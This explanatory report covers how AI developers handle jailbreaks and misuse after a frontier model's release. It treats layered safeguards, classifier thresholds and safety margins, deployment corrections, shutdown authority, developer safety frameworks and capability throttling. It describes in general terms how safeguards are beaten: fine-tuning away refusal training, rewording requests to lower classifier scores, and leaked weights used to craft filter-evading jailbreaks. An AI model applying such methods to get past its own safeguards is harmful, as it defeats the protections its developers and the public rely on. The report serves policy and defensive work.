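# Responding to jailbreaks and misuse of frontier AI models after release

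## What are jailbreaks, and why plan for them after a model is released?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should have refused. Companies that build the most capable models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and add filters and account rules. Some users get around these safeguards out of curiosity, for research or to do harm. Developers therefore keep changing what a model will do long after its release. They block some requests, pass others to a weaker model, check who their users are and repair safeguards that someone has beaten. Occasionally they withdraw a model. Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, three days after launching it, when the US government acted on a report of a jailbreak.

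*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the system itself knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Jailbreaks are a misuse concern because the user is the adversary and the model is doing what the user asks.

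A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model that qualified last year may not qualify now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 uses the term for large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) at the limit of current capability, especially those that people are likely to use where the stakes are high.

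### How people reach a model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. How much control a developer keeps after release depends mostly on where the weights are stored.

Most people use an app or a website, which sends their questions to a model running on the developer's computers. Programmers send requests through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their own software use the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Businesses often buy access through a cloud reseller. Fable 5, for instance, is available through Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer or a partner runs, so a new filter can reach every user at once. Resellers add a step, though.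 Anthropic brought Fable 5 back to its own products on 1 July, but promised to restore it on the three clouds only "as quickly as possible" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file, which anyone with enough computing power can run on their own or rented machines. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* contrasts these models, which nobody can recall once published, with closed models, which the developer can update, restrict, withdraw and monitor. Websites that host the weights can remove them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, this is a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined misusers, because copies survive elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

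The built-in protections of open-weight models are also easier to remove. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it trivial to disable external filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found from developers' documentation that they rarely report whether they have tested these models for such tampering. Most measures developers take after release therefore apply only to closed models.

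### The layers of safeguards

Developers of closed models combine several safeguards, on the theory that an attacker has to beat all of them. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, describes the usual safeguards in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

The innermost layer is refusal training. After its first training, a model has broad knowledge but no habit of declining requests. The developer then trains it on sample refusals, on people's ratings of its answers, or on ratings by another AI system that follows written principles. This changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge in place. Someone who can fine-tune the model can undo refusal training with a few dozen harmful examples. Too much of it also causes over-refusal, where the model rejects ordinary medical questions. Deleting the dangerous knowledge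 would be better in principle, but Shah and colleagues say that researchers have not yet managed to do this, and that it may damage legitimate uses too much to be practical.

Around the model sit classifiers, smaller automated systems that read requests or outputs and flag or block dangerous ones. Developers build them in several ways, and the choice is largely about cost:

- A second language model can simply answer the question of whether a text is harmful. This is quick to set up, and expensive at scale because the second model has to read everything.
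- A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build and costs less per request. It can check an answer while the main model is still writing it.
- A probe is a very small classifier that looks at the main model's internal calculations instead of its words. It adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model.

A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low enough to block a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model and expected users to find the result frustrating.

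The next layer is the rules about accounts. A developer can verify a customer's identity, cap the number of requests, suspend an account or ban it. It can also loosen the other layers for people it has checked, which is known as trusted access. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it.

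In the last layer, developers search stored logs for misuse after the fact, and people review the doubtful cases. This can reveal patterns that show only over weeks or across several accounts, which a classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss. Users lose some privacy as a result. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and it admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the policy "carries real costs" with those customers.

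If three layers of safeguards each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, one request in a thousand would get past all three. An attacker would get through more often than that, because attackers look for requests that all the layers miss.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. Suppose a library's chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel. An oddly worded question that makes it reveal who did it in one detective story, but doesn't work for other books, is a narrow jailbreak. It would be a universal jailbreak if anyone could paste the same paragraph in front of any question and get the ending of any novel in the catalogue.

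The difference matters because an attack usually takes many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step and then have to look for another jailbreak for the next.

Sources define a universal jailbreak slightly differently. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it opens an entire class of harmful behaviours, which could all be in cybersecurity. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it by the range of requests, possibly in unrelated fields, that one added text unlocks. It proposes distinguishing jailbreaks that cover one field from those that cover several. People can therefore agree on what a technique does but disagree on whether it is universal. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and so obtain something that was probably harmless anyway. This category makes sense given how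 the classifiers work, but it is also convenient for developers, because they decide where the margin ends.

### Dual use

Many dangerous requests don't look dangerous, which makes it harder to decide what to forbid. For example, companies routinely scan their own code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, so that they can fix them. An attacker could use the same list of flaws to break in. The request, the code and the correct answer can be identical in both cases. The difference is who is asking and whether the code's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either from the text.

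Anthropic handles this by sorting cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as debugging. Finding vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use group. The company aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. It does not object in principle to the model finding other flaws, because it believes this helps defenders more than attackers. In practice, the safety margin also blocks a large share of low-risk requests.

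Biology has the same difficulty, since knowledge that helps with a vaccine can also help someone modify a pathogen. The overlap varies, though. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to defend against, because the developer gives up less by blocking it.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Developers hire people to attack a model before launch, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic says that its own staff, outside firms and two governments spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. Testing before launch is not enough, for several reasons.

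One reason to plan for jailbreaks is that a model learns what to refuse from examples, not from a complete written rule. The developer collects examples of requests to refuse and requests to answer, and training finds a boundary that separates them. That boundary is unreliable where there are few examples. CNAS notes that better data makes the boundary more accurate but never exact, so some harmful requests will always fall on the permitted side. An attacker needs only one of these requests, so testers would have to find them all to prevent misuse.

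Attackers also have more time than the developer's testers. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a hundred thousand of them spent an hour trying to break it, they would spend thousands of hours in total, and attempts continue after launch. Shah and colleagues concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers, and recommend giving the testers unfair advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened version of them. These advantages help, but testing can still only estimate what attackers will do after release.

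Repairs also depend on discovering attacks, because a developer needs examples of an attack to train a model against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a game of cat and mouse in which each side keeps responding to the other.

A model may become more capable after it has been tested. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an early proposal for handling incidents after release, recommends planning both for dangers that pre-release checks miss and for dangers that arise when somebody improves a model already in use. Outsiders make such improvements with scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024 the best external scaffolding raised success on a standard set of programming tasks by almost 40%.

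Developers openly say they don't expect to prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to them. A company has an interest in lowering expectations, so its statement alone would be weak evidence. But the government testers, who have less reason to excuse the company, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined by the end of 2025.

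Safeguards are still useful. CNAS itself argues that good defences can make attacks rare and laborious. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was that any jailbreak should be either narrow or very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch whatever succeeds. Strong safeguards on the leading models also give defenders time to prepare before the same capabilities become cheaper to reproduce and widely available. The UK AI Security Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

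### What happens when someone finds one

If jailbreaks will keep appearing, developers need a routine for dealing with them. No industry standard defines one, but what developers do and what outsiders propose fit a cycle of seven steps: detect, confirm, grade, contain, repair, disclose, and restore.

A developer may learn of a jailbreak from its own logs, a researcher's report, or a boast on social media. Confirming the jailbreak is a separate step because claims are often wrong or disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5's launch and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce each reported attack and its variants, then try them on other companies' models. This would also help them grade the jailbreak by how much harm it makes possible. Even a clever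 jailbreak is a small problem if it yields only what any free model will do.

Containment limits the damage while the cause remains. The developer can suspend the accounts involved, block a category of requests, open the model only to verified users, or shut it off. Capability throttling means reducing what a deployed model will do for some requests or some users without withdrawing it. The term is not settled, so a literature search has to include the other words used for these measures. *Deployment corrections* lists user-based restrictions, limits on access frequency, and restrictions on capabilities or features, while the Frontier Model Forum puts similar measures under access control and under detection and intervention. Others describe the mechanism. Bansal writes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that the system "routes" flagged requests to a weaker "fallback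 model", which for Fable 5 is the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Repairing a safeguard means changing it so that the technique stops working, then attacking it again to check. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and leaving the rest alone. Retraining a classifier, however, shifts the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, so it may start blocking harmless requests near that boundary. This happened with Fable 5, whose new classifier stops the reported technique but also interrupts routine coding more often.

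*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test of how models hold up under attack, treats public disclosure as irreversible and weighs each decision to publish against the worst harm that could realistically follow. Telling the affected developer privately carries less risk than telling the public, so the two often happen at different times.

These steps can happen in a different order. In June 2026 containment came first, and the model was offline while the company and the government still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Work to restore access can also continue after a relaunch. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the stricter classifier, and Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to let more harmless requests through.

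## What can a developer restrict once a model is in use, and who decides?

A developer can restrict a released model in many ways, the most drastic of which is to take it offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The fullest early list is in *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper adapts the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins to models that customers use through an API. It defines a deployment correction as a restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to a danger.

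### Five kinds of restriction

The narrowest restrictions apply to particular users. A developer can put a person or group on a blocklist, or use an allowlist to admit only customers it has checked. Blocking works against an abuser the developer has identified, but it works poorly when the abuser opens new accounts or reaches the model through another company's app, where the developer may not know who the user is. An allowlist also keeps out abusers the developer hasn't identified, but it excludes every honest customer the developer hasn't checked.

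Frequency limits restrict how many prompts people can send, how often the model can call other software, or how many people and apps can use it. They reduce harms that depend on volume, such as mass phishing, but not the harm from a single answer that contains a weapon design. In one of the paper's invented cases, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts. This lets start-ups build uninterrupted agents (programs that use the model to carry out long tasks), and a political group uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. It lifts the cap again several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

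Restrictions on capabilities or features are the most varied. A developer can filter out outputs that look like malware, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, or shorten its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The developer can also try to train a dangerous ability out of the model. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a little fine-tuning may restore an "unlearned" ability, and that a model may infer the missing knowledge from what it retains.

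A developer can impose use-case restrictions by banning certain applications of the model, replacing it with a version trained for one narrow job, or cutting its access to tools such as a web browser. A ban in the terms of service gives the developer grounds to penalise customers who break it, but does not by itself prevent them from doing so. To enforce the ban, the developer has to know how customers are using the model.

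The last group of restrictions covers shutdown. The developer can withdraw the model, and perhaps earlier versions that may share the fault. It can also cut power to the machines running the model, delete the model, or promise not to bring it back until an independent reviewer agrees.

The paper gives no timings, but the way each measure works suggests rough ones:

| Restriction | Who bears the cost | How fast it can start | How the developer undoes it |
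|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The blocked users, some of them innocent | Minutes, once the developer knows the account | Reinstates the account |
| Allowlist | Every customer not yet checked | Minutes if the list exists, weeks if not | Checks more people or reopens access |
| Frequency limit | Heavy users, especially automated services | Minutes | Raises the cap |
| Capability or feature limit | Customers who need the feature or whose work resembles misuse | Minutes to switch off a feature, weeks or more to retrain | Switches it back on, or returns to an earlier version |
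| Use-case limit | Customers in the banned field | Minutes for tools, longer for rules that need notice and checks | Changes the terms or restores the tools |
| Shutdown | All customers and the people they serve | Minutes | Restores access after repair, unless it has deleted the model |

Developers can combine these restrictions. For example, outside auditors might keep the full model and the ability to fine-tune it, while other customers lose both. But even a mild restriction can break a customer's software. If the developer shortens the context window, programs that send prompts longer than the new limit stop working.

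### A shorter ladder

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed a simpler scheme in which more dangerous jailbreaks get a stronger and faster response. Its example responses, from mildest to strongest, are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and cutting off public access.

*Deployment corrections* is mainly advice to developers, while CNAS wants the US government to assess each jailbreak and base its response on the result. Officials could also respond without changing the model. For example, if a jailbreak gives more people the means to carry out cyberattacks, CNAS suggests that officials help the likely targets strengthen their systems.

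CNAS's four-rung ladder is easier to use in a hurry than a menu of twenty items, but its two lowest rungs are repairs, which take time. While engineers write and test a patch for a jailbreak, the model stays exposed unless the developer also restricts something. *Deployment corrections* avoids this problem by separating containment from repair. The developer first disables the abuser's account, then fixes the cause. Frequency and feature limits would fill the gap in CNAS's ladder, and CNAS may not mean to exclude them, since it offers its rungs only as a range.

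### A worked scenario

*Deployment corrections* divides an incident into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. One scenario involves jailbreaks, which the paper calls prompt injections. A fictional Company C has sold access to Model C for six months. The model is better at scientific research than any rival, and the company's filters have so far prevented misuse. Then the weights of another company's best model, OpenModel, leak, and people use it to write jailbreaks that get past Company C's filters.

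1. Company C's monitoring software flags a rise in jailbreak attempts and in badly disguised dangerous outputs. At almost the same time, people on Twitter boast of their successes.
2. The software automatically removes the users it has flagged.
3. Reports come in that many attacks went unnoticed and that the model has given out dangerous biological information. The security team alerts the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting.
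4. The company considers keeping the model open to allowlisted customers and testers. It decides against this because attackers could use OpenModel to hack into those accounts and carry on from there. It withdraws Model C from everyone.
5. Staff help safety-critical customers first, moving them to less capable systems or human operators. They also tell government agencies and other developers, and discuss whether other models have to come down too.
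6. Company C gets hold of OpenModel and uses it to train its detection systems against the new attacks. It tests the result, possibly with outside experts, and then restores access.

In this scenario, a company could reasonably go straight to a shutdown because it couldn't fix the vulnerabilities fast enough, and the one partial measure it considered, the allowlist, was itself open to attack. It is also an easy case, because nobody in the scenario disputes that the jailbreaks work or that the information is dangerous, so it offers little help with a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

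### Agreeing on triggers and fallbacks in advance

The paper's longest advice is about preparation, mainly because automated systems can do a lot of damage before people have met to discuss a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. An unprepared developer has to work out during the incident who may act, whether its contracts allow the restriction, and which customers would be in danger without the model. Any of these questions can delay the decision, but a developer that has answered them in advance only has to recognise the situation.

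A trigger is the evidence that sets off a response. In the paper's example, a model makes biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar capabilities to design a harmless organism. The company then holds an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous-generation model until it has fixed the problem.

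The first half of that trigger comes late, because by then someone already has the design. The paper accepts that containment may have failed at that point, but argues that a restriction can still prevent the next case. The harmless organism would give an earlier warning but produce more false alarms, because many legitimate biologists design harmless organisms. Someone still has to judge the evidence, even with a written threshold.

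False alarms also do harm, because staff who see too many stop taking alerts seriously. The paper therefore recommends a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown. It also recommends giving people a way to act when no threshold covers an incident, because nobody can predict every danger.

If a model becomes unavailable, customers can fall back on an older model, ordinary software or a person. A mental health service that uses the model to sort incoming messages, for example, might need staff who can sort them by hand. The paper proposes that contracts require such fallbacks, especially for safety-critical uses, so that the developer can shut the model down without endangering the customer's users. Customers may neglect their fallbacks, however. The paper suggests that in a few settings, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting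 the model's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Who may order a shutdown at night?

*Deployment corrections* argues that software should act alone where people would be too slow, though it does not recommend how a company should divide authority. For instance, a filter has to block a pathogen design before the user sees it. For other decisions, the paper points to companies that let junior staff stop the work. Toyota gave every production-line worker a cord that could pause the line, and Amazon lets customer-service agents take a defective product off sale.

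In another of the paper's scenarios, the model itself is hacking other users' requests, but the question of who has authority to act would be the same for a jailbreak. Between 1 and 2 a.m., the model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. Once customers have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team on duty has concluded that this is a hack. The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The team leader consults the company's playbook, decides that the risk, the scale and the unknown cause justify acting without further approval, and orders a full shutdown.

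Whether this works in a real company depends on more than the playbook, because a team leader who expects to be fired over a false alarm will probably call the chief executive before acting.

The rules for pausing vaccine trials could be adapted for AI models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company running a trial or its independent safety board could pause it after a participant fell ill. To restart, the company needed an investigation, a recommendation from the board and the agreement of regulators. AstraZeneca had to get approval in five countries to continue one trial. A similar rule for AI would let one person stop a model but require several to bring it back. The paper mentions this process only as an illustration and calls it potentially cumbersome. That is a drawback because people who expect a slow return will hesitate to stop the model.

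Cloud companies may also be able to restrict a model. Most large AI deployments run on their machines, where they could shut down even an open-weight model that its developer no longer controls. The paper recommends that developers, cloud companies and regulators agree beforehand on who is responsible for what.

### What customers can expect, and when access returns

The paper recommends that a developer restricting a model contact safety-critical customers first and explain their alternatives. For individual subscribers, a public announcement and an email may be enough. The paper also suggests compensation, such as credit towards future use for individuals and money for businesses that lost income. It is less clear what the law requires and what the customers' own customers should get.

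Contracts can also lead a developer to restore a model too early. Some contracts guarantee that a service will be available a minimum share of the time, or that the provider will resolve an incident by a deadline. The paper recommends emergency exceptions so that a developer doesn't have to choose between breaking a contract and restoring a dangerous model.

The criteria for restoring access are the least developed part of the proposal. The paper recommends extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors and red-teamers, and an "extremely high bar" for any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. It also recommends that developers consider retiring a model they can't reliably fix. But it doesn't specify what tests a model must pass, and it lists the requirements for redeployment among its questions for future research.

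For jailbreaks, a realistic test would check whether the reported technique and its close variants still work, how much effort a new attack takes, and what an attacker would gain from it. The test can't require that the model be unbreakable, because every system the UK AI Security Institute had examined by the end of 2025 would have failed. The developer and the government would have to agree on acceptable results, preferably before the model goes offline.

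### What developers promise in their own frameworks

Many developers now publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight for halting development. These conditions typically commit a developer to holding a model back if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are in place. They don't settle what the developer should do if someone defeats those safeguards later.

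According to a 2024 article in Tech Policy Press, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

Anthropic's policy at that time did promise to develop procedures for "responding to severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in deployed models". Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned, no longer includes that promise. None of the five changes that Anthropic lists for this version concerns jailbreaks or the withdrawal of a model. Anthropic may well have internal procedures, but outsiders can't see them and so can't hold the company to them.

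For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises in the policy to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). It expects these to remain hard to get around reliably, but says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although the June jailbreak involved cybersecurity.

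Anthropic's promises to pause have also become narrower. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Both commitments apply only to models that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Otherwise, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing".

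Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is good enough and what that means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision only afterwards, but they must approve it if it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. If Anthropic changes a safeguard that it has described publicly, it will generally report the change in its next Risk Report, published every three to six months. These rules don't cover urgent decisions that engineers have to make outside working hours.

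The misuse section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, devotes two sentences to what happens after release. Under these, the company "may" update its risk assessments and safeguards after incidents, and an unnamed "appropriate governance function" will review any material change to the safety case, the company's written argument that the model is safe enough. Neither sentence mentions restricting or withdrawing a model. Google (2026) names the forum that approves new models, Launch Review, and describes continuous monitoring for misuse after launch. Google is therefore clearer about who approves a model's release than about who would withdraw it. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

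In the passages of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that METR quotes, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a tracked field until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm. The company can decide for itself what counts as sufficient. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

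OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on legal requirements in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. It applied the framework in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is some evidence that a threshold set in advance can lead to a quick public warning. But no customers depended on Astra yet, so the announcement was much easier for OpenAI to make than restricting a released model would have been.

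### Does commercial pressure make developers act too late?

When a developer restricts its model, customers immediately complain, ask for refunds or move to a competitor. If the restriction prevents an attack, most of the benefit goes to people who will never know about it. *Deployment corrections* predicts that the harm to developers will grow as more businesses build on these models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to rely on them.

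The frameworks partly support this objection, because they let developers take their rivals' behaviour into account. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind reasons that its model adds little risk if a similarly capable public model has few safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since restricting one model achieves less when the same help is available elsewhere, but it also means that one careless company can weaken everyone's standards.

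*Deployment corrections* replies that developers will act sooner if they have cheaper options than a shutdown. To take invented figures, suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $100 million and prevent misuse that would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer considers only its own money, it should shut the model down once it thinks the danger is more than 50% likely to be real. A narrower restriction that costs $5 million and prevents 80% of the misuse would be worth imposing at a probability of just over 3%, so the developer could act on much weaker evidence.

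The same figures show where the reply fails. With the narrower restriction in place, the developer can still expect to lose at most $40 million from misuse, which is less than a shutdown would cost, so it would leave the model running even if it were certain of the danger. Suppose that, without the restriction, the misuse would also do $1.8 billion of damage to other people. The restriction would still leave $400 million of total harm, and a shutdown would be justified if the probability of the danger were 25%, ignoring the cost to customers. Cheap restrictions therefore make early action more likely, but they can also give a developer a reason never to shut the model down.

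Fable 5 roughly fits this pattern. Anthropic accepted the cost of a wide safety margin at launch, but took the model offline only when the government intervened. Money may not have been the reason Anthropic kept it online until then, because the company also disputed how serious the jailbreak was.

Changing a developer's incentive to keep a dangerous model running would take action from outside the company. *Deployment corrections* suggests penalties for developers that fail to withdraw a dangerous model promptly, and financial rewards for those that invest in the ability to do so. It also suggests a mutual insurance club, like those shipowners use to pool large losses. The club could repay a developer part of what it loses by pulling a model, but it would need rules to stop members from taking payouts without contributing their share.

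## How does capability throttling work in deployed models?

Capability throttling leaves a model in service, so a developer can keep throttling on all the time, not only in an emergency. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with throttling in June 2026. OpenAI had used its own version since February, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### One request through Fable 5

Suppose a programmer pastes the code of an online shop's payment page into Fable 5 and asks it to find a security flaw and write an exploit, a program or input that uses a flaw to break in.

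1. While Fable 5 processes her request, a probe checks the model's internal calculations. The probe screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity.
2. A second language model, trained as a classifier, reads the exchange. Its verdict and the probe's result together determine whether the system blocks the request.
3. Anthropic trained the classifier to tell apart four categories of cybersecurity work. Writing exploits belongs to high-risk dual use, so the system blocks the request.
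4. A notice tells the programmer about the block, and the system sends her request to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8.
5. Opus 4.8 responds. It may refuse too, or do part of the job less well than Fable 5 would have.

SC Media reports that Fable 5 had this two-stage check at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, gives more detail. The probe uses little enough compute to run on everything, and the classifier, which uses more, reads only what the probe passes on. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added attacks written by automated red-teamers. Anthropic gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

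A fallback protects people only if the older model can't do the dangerous task itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all the company's tests of hacking ability, so the model performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told Information Age (*Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*) that when he gave Fable 5 authorised, multi-step exploitation work, it handed every turn to Opus 4.8.

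Fable 5 launched with the same arrangement for biology, chemistry, and suspected distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model.

### What the four categories allow

Anthropic published its list of categories after Fable 5 returned in July:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, moving stolen data | Block every request |
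| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block until it can tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, accepting some mistaken blocks |

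The prohibited category covers activities that help attackers much more than defenders. Defenders use some of these techniques, such as moving data out of a system to see whether anyone notices, but Anthropic blocks them because they appear so often in real attacks. High-risk activities, by contrast, are routine work for security professionals but would be crimes without the client's permission.

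For vulnerability finding, Anthropic aims to block only what other widely available models could not do, but its safety margin also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, including searches for easier flaws. If several other models can find a flaw, a refusal from Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker and makes the flaw harder for the owner to fix. Anthropic is stricter about exploits and blocks Fable 5 from generating them automatically, because attackers can sometimes build one from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that repairs it.

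The rule on vulnerabilities makes sense as a policy but is hard to apply to a single request. Before the model has searched the code, nobody knows what flaws are in it or how hard they are to find, so the classifier has to predict both. The correct decision also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, follows a simpler rule. It may search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can detect which one a user has supplied. The rule still fails in some cases, because honest researchers also study binaries and anyone can download the source code of open-source software.

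### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 partly because a mistake would be more serious with a stronger model. It also wanted to release the model before its classifiers were precise. It later explained that, for biology, the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

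A wide margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and a request for ransomware scores 75. If the developer blocks everything above 70, an attacker can get through with a wording that lowers the score by 10. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the wording has to lower the score by at least 35. A weaker jailbreak would let through only requests that scored just over 40, most of which were harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks everyone whose requests score between 40 and 70.

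Security workers and biologists bear most of that burden, while lawyers and accountants get nearly the full model. The blocked users are little worse off than they would be under a delayed release, since they still have Opus 4.8. They have a stronger complaint if the margin stays wide after the developer has had time to narrow it.

### Why a flag should lead to a fallback more often than a ban

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

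| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 50,000 | About 9,950,000 | 9,999,900 |

Only about 0.2% of the flags are correct (99 of about 50,100). The classifier is rarely wrong about any single request, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that its false flags far outnumber its correct ones.

If the developer banned an account after every flag, it could ban 50,000 honest customers in a day while removing at most 99 abusers. If flagged requests fall back to a weaker model instead, honest customers get a weaker answer to one request. Abusers don't get the stronger model's help with the flagged request, though they can try again.

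Widening the margin also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier catches the last malicious request, and the false-positive rate doubles to 1%. The developer then blocks another 50,000 harmless requests a day to stop one more attack. That could be worthwhile if the attack would shut down a hospital, but probably not if it would deface a website.

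Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag. If errors are independent, a customer who sends 20 harmless requests a day has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of three or more. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that OpenAI's coding service, Codex, sends a flagged GPT-5.3-Codex request to the less capable GPT-5.2. After repeated flags, it can send all of the customer's requests to GPT-5.2 until the customer gets trusted access or the restriction lapses.

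But a classifier's errors often aren't independent. Security professionals send similar requests all day, and if the classifier wrongly flags one, it will probably wrongly flag the next. Acting only on repeated flags therefore spares most ordinary customers but can affect security professionals the most.

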